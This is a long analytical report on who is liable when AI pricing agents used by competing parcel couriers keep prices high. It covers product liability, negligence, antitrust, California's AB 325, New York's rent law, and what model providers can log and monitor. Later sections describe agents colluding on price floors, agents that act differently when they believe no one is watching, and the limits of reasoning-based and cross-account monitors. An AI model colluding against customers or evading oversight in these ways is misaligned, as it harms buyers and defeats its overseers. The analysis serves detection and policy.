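Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer even if they have no contract with it. Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

US law has not settled whether a model is a product or a service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that plaintiffs harmed by a service normally have to prove negligence rather than rely on product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI on a product liability theory, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law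 firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict or product liability fits well where an AI system is purely a tool, and less well where harm results from a person and the system sharing authority over time. A courier's agent that has set prices for months, while a manager revised its goals and approved its exceptions, seems closer to the second case.

Even if the model is a product, a plaintiff has to identify a defect. US law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. The manufacturing category hardly applies, because every copy of the model is the same. For a design defect, many states require a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm. One possible alternative comes from the laboratory markets in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where telling both agents to consider only the current round removed the overcharge. But a general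 model that ignored the future would be useless for scheduling vans or planning a budget. The argument is more plausible against a pricing application, because its developer could change how it reacts to rivals without making the model worse for other uses.

A claim for failure to warn is even weaker. Warnings work when the person who reads them wants to avoid the danger, but a courier that learns its agent tends to keep prices high may welcome that tendency.

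The largest obstacle is that parcel customers lose only money, while product liability covers injuries and property damage. US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, and the customers have no contract with the provider. A product liability claim would therefore not cover the $80,000 they overpay each month, even if a court found that the model was a product and its pricing was defective.

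*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another theory, unjust enrichment, under which a court makes a company give up profits it gained unjustly at others' expense. The award depends on the defendant's gain rather than the victim's injury, so this theory might avoid the problem of financial loss. But victims would recover little from a model provider, because the couriers keep the extra $48,000 a month and the provider receives only its usual fees, which it can defend as payment for a lawful service.

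EU Directive 2024/2853, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could protect some developers of open-weight models.

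This makes little difference to a cartel's customers. Under the directive a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and an expensive parcel is not unsafe. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for losses that result from:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
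- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. An online shop that sends parcels is excluded both because it is a company and because it has lost only money. The UK's older product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, likewise covers injury and damage to private property but not an overcharge.

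### A duty of care towards a cartel's customers

Negligence does not depend on whether a model is a product. UK law requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm and loss (*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026). US law has much the same structure. In Europe, victims of fault-based wrongs rely on national rules because the EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025.

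Foreseeability is the easiest part of the claim to prove, and it is becoming easier. Conspiracy law requires knowledge of the particular cartel, but here it is enough that a reasonable company would have anticipated the harm. Fish and colleagues published their first results in 2024, and several other groups have since found high prices in similar markets. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the risks of agents become widely known. The prediction applies more strongly to providers, because they can run such tests on their own models before release. According to PYMNTS's summary, Frankfurt Kurnit adds that care which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are settled.

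Causation is harder to prove because the deployer, here the courier, stands between the provider and the customer. The courier states the goal, supplies the data and can reject the price. The provider may still be liable, because a foreseeable decision by someone else need not break the chain of causation. According to PYMNTS, AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, also stops defendants from blaming the system itself, whether they built it, changed it or only used it. A plaintiff must still show that the provider's carelessness caused the loss.

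To prove that the model raised prices, the customers would have to show what the couriers would have charged with a different or better-tested model. Mixing models did not clearly lower prices in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, so showing only that the couriers shared a model would prove very little. Evidence about a particular model could be stronger. If an expert ran the couriers' own agents in a simulated market and the price fell from $9 to $8.20 when only the model changed, the customers could attribute 80 cents of the overcharge to the model. They would still have to prove that a careful provider would have noticed and fixed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders struggle to trace harm to a design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks.

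The rule on financial loss applies here too. English courts have applied it since *Spartan Steel*, a 1973 Court of Appeal decision. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a metal factory's furnace. The factory recovered for the batch spoiled in the furnace, including the profit on it, but not for the profit on the batches it could not melt while the power was off. In 2019 the California Supreme Court similarly refused to compensate businesses that lost trade after a large gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage.

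Judges often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm because they worry that such harm spreads without limit. If a cut cable stops a factory, everyone who trades with it can lose money, and a pricing tendency in a popular model could affect buyers in thousands of markets. The exceptions are mostly for advisers who know who will rely on their advice. The parcel customers seem to fall outside that exception because only the couriers rely on the model's advice.

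Courts could expand the exceptions, and a provider that had measured a large overcharge and released the model anyway would get little sympathy. But if a court allowed the claim in Case 1, the software supplier would oddly have to pay damages while the couriers that kept the extra profit owed nothing, because antitrust law lets them follow one another's prices. Judges are likely to let legislators decide whether to impose that liability.

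### One screening tool for many employers

Discrimination law protects people from some purely financial losses, such as the loss of a job. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, it has also reached a software vendor.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a history of anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites that run on Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed, reasoning that federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents and that the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that mechanically applies an employer's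 own criteria.

The "agent" in this argument is the vendor, a company acting for others, not the software. A principal is usually liable for what its agent does, but here the statutes made the agent directly liable as well.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. This preliminary step let others receive notice and join, but it did not decide whether the tools discriminate. In June 2026 PYMNTS still described the case as an early preview of how courts might assign responsibility.

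The case may help drivers whom all four couriers reject. If each courier had its own screening tool, the drivers would need four lawsuits, each about a different system. A shared tool's correlated errors harm the same people repeatedly, but those people could challenge one system using one set of records. Lin saw the effect of Workday's recommendations on older applicants as a common question, even though they had applied for different jobs with different employers.

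The theory helps a driver only if the tool disadvantages a protected group. If the tool wrongly rejects the same 1,000 drivers because they format their work history unusually, they have no discrimination claim unless that formatting is linked to age, race or another protected trait. The Sherman Act also has no clause that makes a company liable simply for being an employer's agent, so identical rejections are not a boycott merely because one vendor produced them.

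A foundation model provider is further removed from the hiring decision than Workday. The employers delegated screening to Workday, which sold a product for that purpose. If a vendor builds such a product on a general model, the model's provider has supplied a component, and no employer has delegated screening to it. A provider that sold its own hiring agent would be in Workday's position.

### What contracts can shift

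Providers use their terms to shift risk in three ways. They forbid illegal conduct in a usage policy. They disclaim any promises about the model's output, and often cap their liability to the customer. They also require the customer to indemnify them, which means covering the cost of certain claims by others, as Anthropic's commercial terms do.

The disclaimer matters most when the customer loses, as the firms did in the Gemini-only runs where the price never fell from its opening level. A courier with such an agent could blame the provider, but their contract would probably leave the courier with the loss. If the contract capped claims at a year's fees and the courier paid $2,000 a month, it could recover at most $24,000.

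None of these terms binds a parcel customer, who never agreed to them. Frankfurt Kurnit, as quoted by PYMNTS, writes that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent.

A usage ban can still help the provider when outsiders sue, because it is evidence of what the provider intended. In *Cox*, Thomas mentioned the company's contractual ban on infringement and relied on its warnings and suspensions when he found no inducement. A ban that the sales staff contradict would be much weaker evidence. In Case 4, a jury would hear about both the clause against price fixing and the promise to end price wars.

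An indemnity protects the provider only to the extent that the customer can pay. In the courier example, a month of trebled overcharges comes to $240,000, equal to what all four couriers together earn that month before fixed costs. If they went bankrupt, they could not reimburse the provider. US courts may also refuse to enforce a promise to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so a provider that had knowingly joined the cartel could not rely on its customers' indemnities.

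### Unfair methods of competition

The Federal Trade Commission can act where private plaintiffs cannot. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", which the Supreme Court has long read as covering more than the other antitrust laws do. The FTC does not always have to prove an agreement. It has used section 5 against companies that invited a rival to collude when the rival did not accept, which section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover.

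The closest precedent for Case 1 went against the FTC. In the 1970s four companies made the lead compounds that refiners added to petrol to prevent engine knock. Among other practices, they gave customers more notice of price rises than their contracts required, and some promised each buyer the lowest price they offered anyone. The FTC ordered them to stop, arguing that these practices made it easier for the four to keep prices high. It did not allege an agreement. A federal appeals court set the order aside in 1984, in a case usually called *Ethyl*. The judges held that when firms have acted independently, the FTC needs at least some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

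A provider that sells a general model for ordinary reasons should pass that test, and so should couriers that use it to save staff time. The provider would be more exposed if it knew that a default raised prices and kept it because business customers liked the higher margins. That would be evidence of purpose, even if the couriers knew nothing about it and a hub-and-spoke claim failed for lack of a rim.

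Section 5 of the FTC Act also fits case 4. The FTC could treat the sales pitch as an invitation to collude and would not have to show that any courier signed up because of it. Most earlier invitation cases involved a firm approaching its own competitor, so applying them to a supplier would extend them, but the supplier's message to each courier has the same purpose.

Under section 5, the FTC can order a company to change its conduct, but it cannot fine the company for a first violation of this kind or compensate the people who overpaid, and private plaintiffs cannot sue. The power still suits this problem because an order could require the provider to change a default for every customer at once, which a damages award to parcel senders in one city would not do.

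## Statutes on shared pricing algorithms

Since 2024, several US states and 14 cities and counties have passed laws about pricing algorithms, mostly in response to the dispute over RealPage's rent software. Nearly all of them cover only rented homes. California's law applies to every industry, so it is the one that could affect the four couriers and their model provider. (Laws on "surveillance pricing" are separate, because they restrict how a seller uses a shopper's personal data.)

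### California's AB 325

California's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, effective 1 January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that uses "competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The bill counts pay for employees and independent contractors as a price, so the definition also covers a tool that sets drivers' pay.

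One of AB 325's two bans covers using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Such conspiracies were already illegal, and *AB 325 and SB 763*, a Daily Journal article by Davis Polk lawyers, describes the amendment as covering the "same prohibited conduct".

The other ban applies to anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm and coerces another person to adopt its recommended price. It does not require a conspiracy, so one vendor and one customer could be enough for a violation. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* points out that the statute does not define "coerces". A marketplace that hid the listings of sellers who rejected its suggested prices would be a good test of what the word covers.

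Earlier drafts would have banned more. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version that banned distributing a common pricing algorithm to two or more persons, intending them to use it to price similar products. That wording could have applied to a vendor whose customers had no agreement with one another. Legislators also dropped an initial plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

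The amendment that matters most in practice may be the one that changes what a complaint must allege. A plaintiff under the Cartwright Act now has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but not facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". The law firm Jones Walker reads this as a rejection of the federal standard from *Twombly*. The two standards may be closer than that suggests, since *Twombly* also requires the alleged conspiracy to be plausible. The new rule should help plaintiffs most when rivals' prices match but each firm could have been watching the others. A federal judge would usually dismiss such a complaint, while a California judge can more easily let it go to discovery.

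A companion law, SB 763, raised the criminal penalty for companies to $6 million and created civil penalties of up to $1 million in cases brought by state enforcers, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

In June 2026, drivers sued in federal court in Sacramento in one of the first cases to rely on AB 325. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* reports that they accuse Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven, Albertsons and other fuel retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to Kalibrate, a software company. The alleged overcharge is as much as 22 cents a gallon for petrol and 33 cents for diesel, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Using AI to Inflate Prices in California* (2026).

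The drivers sued in federal court, but only under California law. Federal courts normally follow their own procedural rules, and it "remains to be seen" whether they will apply the new pleading standard, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026). The case may also never settle how the statute treats a tool that reads only public prices, because the drivers allege that the retailers shared confidential data.

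### New York's law on rents

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers residential landlords, property managers and the companies that supply them with software. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7882* (2025) is built around a "coordinating function", which software performs if it does all of the following:

1. It collects past or current prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two owners or managers that are not under common ownership.
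2. It processes this information by computation, which includes training an algorithm on it.
3. It recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to an owner or manager.

A landlord breaks the law by setting rents based on such recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard. Under the statute, this is itself an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that a second landlord agreed to anything. A vendor is liable if it knowingly or recklessly facilitates an agreement between landlords not to compete, and the statute gives operating or licensing coordinating software as an example.

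RealPage challenged the law in federal court as a restriction on speech. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute". According to an MLex summary (2026), New York's attorney general replied that the law regulates conduct, because a landlord's use of the recommendations creates a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision on landlords. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that she treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. A law restricting commercial speech must reasonably fit its goals, and she thought RealPage was likely to show that this one did not. She called the decision a "close call". The attorney general has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in late October,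 according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

If higher courts accept this reasoning, it could also protect model providers, since a price suggested by a general model is also a software-generated recommendation. AB 325's conspiracy ban looks safer from such a challenge than New York's landlord provision, because it restricts recommendations only when they are part of an unlawful agreement.

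### Other states, cities and Congress

The table compares some other measures, based mainly on Greenberg Traurig's summaries and Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). A dash means these summaries mention no requirement about what the defendant knew or intended. All the measures except the federal bill concern housing.

| Measure and status | What it restricts | Covered parties | Mental state | Penalty or remedy |
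|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, in force January 2026 | Software that uses nonpublic competitor data to advise on rents or vacancies | Anyone who uses it to set rents or occupancy | – | State antitrust enforcement |
| New Jersey, in force July 2027 | Using several owners' sensitive data to set or recommend rents, and "parallel pricing coordination" | Owners and software operators | – | State antitrust enforcement |
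| San Francisco (October 2024) and San Diego (June 2025) | Algorithms that use nonpublic competitor data | Landlords | – | Damages and up to $1,000 per violation |
| Philadelphia, in force February 2025 | Rent-setting software | Tenants have sued landlords and a vendor | – | Triple damages or $2,000 per violation |
| Seattle, in force July 2025 | Specified "coordinating services" | Tenants have sued landlords and vendors | – | Up to $7,500 per violation |
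| Spokane, in force January 2026 | Buying coordinating services | Landlords | – | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| Federal Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025, a bill | Sharing competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm | Companies in any industry | Presumes an agreement | Would work through federal antitrust law |

Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the federal bill, which was before the Senate Judiciary Committee in early 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted*. It would change the courier cases more than any of the housing laws would, because a plaintiff in Case 3 could start from a presumption that the couriers had agreed. In 2025, legislators in California, Idaho and Ohio also proposed banning pricing algorithms that use nonpublic competitor data (MultiState, 2026).

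The local penalties are small per violation but can add up. In San Francisco, each month of use in each apartment may count as a separate violation, so a landlord with 100 apartments could owe up to $1.2 million for a year of use. Tenants began suing under several of these ordinances in July and August 2026. Two Seattle suits and one in Philadelphia name RealPage as well as landlords, and one of the Seattle suits also names Yardi.

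### Reading the definitions for a general-purpose model

AB 325's definition was written with shared pricing software in mind. A foundation model easily meets some parts of it, because a model is software and the price it suggests can influence what a courier charges.

The phrase "used by two or more persons" is harder to apply. Thousands of firms use the same model, but each courier's agent also has its own instructions and data. According to a passage quoted in Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law does not restrict firms that use "their own proprietary pricing tools". A courier that built its own agent could argue that the methodology is the whole agent, which no other firm uses. This seems the better reading, because couriers that give their agents opposite pricing goals hardly share a pricing methodology. But if all four couriers bought the same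 dispatch application with the same standing instructions, they would share a methodology whether the term means the model or the whole agent.

An agent that reads only public prices probably uses "competitor data". The statute does not limit the term to confidential data, and Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* warns that the statute has no exception for public information. Once a courier's agent puts a rival's price into its request, the model uses that price to work out its answer. It would then be a weak defense for the provider to say that the agent fetched the price and that the model came with no current data about any courier. Old prices in the training data are a much less convincing example of using competitor data, because they are little help in deciding what a courier should charge today.

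Supplying a model through an interface is almost certainly distribution, because the statute's definition includes "providing access to" an algorithm and making it available "by any means", including by subscription. The definition would also cover a cloud reseller, an application developer and a company that offers open weights for download. But the statute makes distribution unlawful only as part of a conspiracy or together with coercion, which protects all of them.

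New York's definition would fit the agent better than the model, because the agent collects the prices and delivers the recommendation, while the model does the processing in between. A provider that supplied only the model could argue that it licensed a component and did not know what the finished product did. That defence would fail if the provider built the whole product, as in Case 3.

### The courier cases under three kinds of statute

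Only California's law applies to parcel delivery. For comparison, the table also shows how New York's and Connecticut's rules would apply if they covered parcels, ignoring the New York injunction.

| | California | New York's rule | Connecticut's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: public prices | No violation, because there is no agreement | Couriers possibly liable, provider probably not | No violation |
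| Case 2: agents settle on a floor | Depends on whether the agents' bargain counts as the couriers' own | Couriers liable if they were at least reckless, provider probably not | Couriers possibly liable, if the agents exchanged unpublished prices |
| Case 3: pooled data | Couriers and provider liable if the couriers had an agreement that the provider joined | Couriers and provider probably liable | Couriers liable, but the ban is on using the software, not selling it |
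| Case 4: sales pitch | Couriers and provider liable if the pitch produced an agreement | Provider liable if it knowingly facilitated an agreement | No violation |

New York's rule could be broad enough to cover Case 1, in which each courier's agent gathers prices from three rivals, processes them and recommends a price. If "collecting" prices "from" competitors includes reading them on a website, the agent performs a coordinating function, and a courier that knowingly follows its advice has made an unlawful agreement, even if no other party to it can be identified. A court could avoid this result by reading "from" to mean that the competitors supplied the data themselves.

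In California, the provider in Case 1 should still win, but winning may take longer. Customers could allege that four firms charge $9 and run on one model, and their complaint would not have to rule out independent pricing. If a judge found the conspiracy plausible, the provider would have to hand over documents before it could show that there was no conspiracy.

New York's mental state requirement fits Case 2 better than conspiracy law's does. A courier that never read its agent's logs may well be reckless, so not reading them would protect it much less than it would under conspiracy law.

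The coercion ban could matter in Case 3 even without a rim, that is, an agreement among the couriers. If the provider threatened to cut off any courier that ignored its recommended price, evidence from a single courier might be enough to show a violation. It would be harder to tell whether a discount for following the recommendation counts as coercion, or whether software that makes rejecting a price slow and awkward does.

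### Whether such laws are worth having

Supporters argue that ordinary antitrust law requires evidence that software makes hard to find. The Assembly committee described algorithmic price fixing as more difficult to detect than older forms, "let alone prove in court". In *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), from the Office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the bill's author said that price fixing is cheating whether people meet in person or use technology. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Applauds New York's Landmark Statewide Ban on Rent Collusion Software* supports New York's law on the more specific ground that property managers follow the software's recommendations the vast majority of the time.

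The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 325 because it thought the bill would ban "extremely common tools" and relied on "ill-defined terms", according to Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices*. It also argued that price fixing was already illegal. The bill's definition of a common pricing algorithm supports part of the Chamber's complaint, since it arguably covers a spreadsheet template into which two shops type each other's advertised prices. But the shops break the law only if they conspire or coerce someone, so the broad definition does less harm than it might.

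That answer leaves a gap, because a law that still requires a conspiracy does little about coordination without one. New York avoided this by treating a landlord's reliance on the software as an agreement, but its rule may also cover landlords who use the software only to look at public listings. Wolters Kluwer (2025) doubts that competition policy can justify restricting pricing algorithms regardless of whether they use nonpublic competitor data. A landlord may lawfully check the neighbours' advertised rents by hand, and using software to do so does not by itself make the landlord less of a competitor.

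Limiting the rule to nonpublic data, as Connecticut does, is the most sensible of the three approaches for general-purpose models. It targets the live pool in Case 3 but not a courier whose agent reads public prices. Connecticut's law would work better if it also covered the company that runs the pool, as New Jersey's will. Neither law would reach a provider that knowingly kept a default that raised prices using only public information.

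## What a provider can see across its customers

Under most of the rules discussed so far, a provider's liability depends partly on what it knows about its customers' coordination. The provider in the courier example could know a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how each courier accesses the model and which privacy terms apply.

### The data a hosted model produces

When an agent runs on the provider's own servers, each request gives the model the agent's standing instructions, its recent messages and any data it has fetched, such as rivals' advertised prices. The model's answer may include a tool call, which is a structured command for the courier's software to, for example, set the Saturday price at $9. The software usually includes the result in the next request. The provider therefore processes the messages an agent sends and receives and the prices it proposes, and knows which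 account made each request and when.

A provider does not necessarily keep any of the data it can see. By default, OpenAI stores logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These can include prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers, which are programs that check text for misuse. Some customers qualify for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. OpenAI still has these customers' account, billing and usage data, and still records changes to their users, projects and access keys.

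According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store conversations by default for most of its models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days. For its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic normally requires 30 days' retention. It may keep a flagged session for up to two years, and it keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero retention. Anthropic usually keeps records of agents that run on its managed service for longer, because it stores their transcripts until the customer deletes them.

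Who holds a customer's data depends on the specific service the customer uses, not just on the cloud. According to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), Microsoft keeps the prompts that customers send to OpenAI's models through Azure, and OpenAI cannot read them. When customers use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, however, Anthropic processes the data. Google sells two versions of Claude, one managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic.

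| How the courier gets the model | Who holds the prompts and answers | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service, default terms | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's own service, zero retention | Only the courier, if it keeps them | Courier's choice |
| Anthropic's own service, most capable models | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock, most capable models | AWS | 30 days |
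| OpenAI's models through Azure | Microsoft | Up to 30 days |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Only the courier, if it keeps them | Courier's choice |

### What the data leaves out

Suppose all four couriers use the same Claude model. The first buys it directly from Anthropic, the second rents it through Bedrock, and the third has an arrangement that keeps the records in its own cloud storage. The fourth uses a dispatch application whose developer buys from Anthropic. Anthropic then holds the text of requests from only the first and fourth couriers, and the fourth's are under the developer's name. Developers can give Anthropic profiles of their customers, which could help to distinguish several couriers within one account, but they don't have to.

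Even with complete records, the provider would not know what the courier charged or how many parcels it carried unless the courier fed its sales data back to the agent. The agent proposes $9, but a manager may change it to $8.50 or offer a large client a private discount.

The provider also has no list of who competes with whom. It could use a model to read each agent's instructions and guess that two customers both deliver parcels in the same city. But if one carries legal documents by bicycle and the other carries furniture by van, their prices have little to do with each other. Antitrust cases often involve major disputes over which products compete, even when both sides have the firms' internal documents.

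How long a provider keeps its customers' text also limits what it can see. High prices are easiest to judge over a year or more, because a single month may have been unusually busy. By the time a pattern was clear, the provider would have deleted most of the text behind it. It could instead keep a short summary of each request, with details such as the product, city and proposed price, but it would have to start before it suspected anyone.

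### What providers already monitor

Both companies enforce their usage policies partly with classifiers and can shut down accounts that break them. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A classifier could probably recognise an agent's plain proposal to fix a price. It would be much less useful in Case 1, where each courier's requests look innocent on their own.

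Providers have met a similar problem with cyberattacks, some of which can be recognized only by looking at several requests together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave reporters, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards.

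Anthropic therefore wants to compare traffic over time and across accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version Anthropic has developed for customers that don't want it to hold their data. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of them for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials.

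The alerts go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. This works well for a bank whose credentials have been stolen. But if the same system detected a $9 price floor, it would alert a courier that was profiting from the floor. The alert would at least make it hard for the courier to claim later that nobody at the firm knew.

OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related interactions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. If OpenAI added a category for price coordination, it might notice that four delivery companies had triggered alerts in that category in one week, but it could not read what their agents had written. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate severe risks,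 but it must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a cartel.

Providers link separate accounts when they investigate organised abuse. OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. Threats found this way include a crime network believed to be based in Cambodia and a Russian influence operation. But in these investigations providers look for accounts that serve one hostile group, whereas the couriers are real businesses with separate owners and ordinary reasons to use the model.

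In these descriptions, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions comparing the agents of competing customers for signs of price coordination. They focus on other harms. Anthropic, for example, stress-tests its policies with outside experts, including specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. The companies may do more than they publish, but a plaintiff could not assume from their public statements that they were watching for cartels.

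Anthropic can also study usage without reading individual conversations, using a tool called Clio that it introduced in December 2024. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out private details, and groups similar summaries under a general description. It drops groups with too few users. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam, and later to compile its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people and businesses use Claude for. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* still lists a help article about Clio.

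Clio might show that many agents set courier prices and that this use was growing. But it is poorly suited to finding a cartel of four firms, because it removes the names and small groups an investigator would need. A provider could build a version that grouped firms by market and looked for unusual similarities within each group, but that would give up much of the privacy Clio was meant to protect.

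Some monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that tools for translating this activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Even a reliable monitor of this kind would examine one agent at a time, so it might detect an agent that meant to keep prices high but would not show whether its rivals had agreed to do the same.

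### Signals of coordination

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests two kinds of monitoring, based on the work of human regulators. Separate overseer agents would watch outcomes, such as prices and bids, for suspiciously stable patterns. They would also watch communication, including agents' messages, the contents of their tool calls and the notes they write to memory. For the couriers, this suggests three signals.

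The strongest sign of harmful coordination is a message between rivals' agents about what to charge customers. The monitor has to distinguish this from legitimate talk about money. A courier's agent can legitimately offer to carry a rival's parcel for $4, but not propose that neither firm charge the public less than $9. A filter that flagged every mention of a price would mostly flag honest deals.

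Another signal is a shared price floor, such as a $9 minimum that the provider finds in all four agents' instructions or notes. The agents could have got it from the same software template or worked it out separately from similar costs. It would be more suspicious if no manager had set the minimum and each agent had written it down shortly after exchanging messages with the others.

The weakest signal of coordination is a similar response to the same event, such as a rise in fuel prices. Suppose a provider finds that when fuel prices jump, two couriers in the same city raise their prices on the same day 70% of the time, while pairs in different cities, which don't compete with each other, do so 65% of the time. The shared model and the common rise in costs then explain most of the similarity, and local demand could explain the other five percentage points.

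Events are more revealing when competitors should react to them differently. If one courier loses a large contract and has idle vans, it has a reason to cut its price while the others do not. An agent that keeps the price at $9 every time this happens is passing up business. This resembles the conduct against self-interest that courts look for, although inertia can also produce it, as it did in the laboratory agents that rarely responded to price cuts.

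Agents' stated reasoning has proved an unreliable sign of collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) concludes that monitoring this reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

Agents may also behave differently when they think someone is watching. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a test that changes only what an agent's instructions say about monitoring, such as whether it is active. If a courier's agent discussed price floors only when it believed nobody was watching, a provider should put little trust in clean logs from that agent.

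### Agent identifiers and activity logs

To compare agents, an investigator has to know which ones dealt with each other and whom they worked for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) examines two tools that could help. An agent identifier signals to people or systems that they are dealing with an AI agent, and can carry details such as who deployed it. An activity log records some of the agent's inputs and outputs.

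Suppose each courier's agent attaches an identifier to every message, naming the courier and the underlying model. The first courier's log shows that its agent messaged the second courier's agent at 10:00 on Tuesday and raised the price to $9 at 10:05. The second courier's log shows the same message arriving and the same increase at 10:07. Each log is weak evidence alone, but an investigator can use the identifiers to match them. This would work even if the two agents ran on different companies' models.

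A provider that hosted both agents could sometimes make this link without identifiers, because the message would appear as an output in one account and as part of an input in the other. The provider could convert each message into a short code, called a hash, and look for hashes that occurred in both accounts, so its staff would not have to read every conversation. This would miss messages that the couriers' software had reformatted, and any conversation in which one side used a cloud service or customer-held storage.

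Logs are only useful if they cover every channel that an agent can use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises firms to record agents' messages and planning as well as their outputs, and to monitor images, files, code and the timing of actions as well as text. Those controls are for the firm that deploys the agent, and a courier that benefits from a price floor has little reason to search its logs for evidence of one. An identifier would not help if the agents coordinated by watching public prices.

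Identifiers also create risks, because a central record of which firms' agents talked to each other would reveal customers, suppliers and planned deals. Chan and colleagues discuss the risks to privacy and the power that such information could give whoever holds it. It would be safer to leave the logs with each company that carries the messages and let an authority demand them when it has grounds for suspicion.

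### Harrington's adoption-rate test

Price data can sometimes be evidence of an agreement even without messages. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, explains why prices should rise with the adoption rate of a vendor's pricing product only if the vendor's clients have an agreement. Harrington discloses that after starting the study he worked for a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of such a product.

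The test relies on how the vendor makes money. Suppose that when the average price is $8, a courier earns $50,000 a month with the software and $46,000 without it, so the software is worth $4,000 a month to the courier. If the vendor instead designed the software to charge $9, a courier would earn $58,000 with it, but could earn $57,000 without it by undercutting the others. The software would then be worth only $1,000, so a vendor selling to firms that decide independently has no reason to raise the average price.

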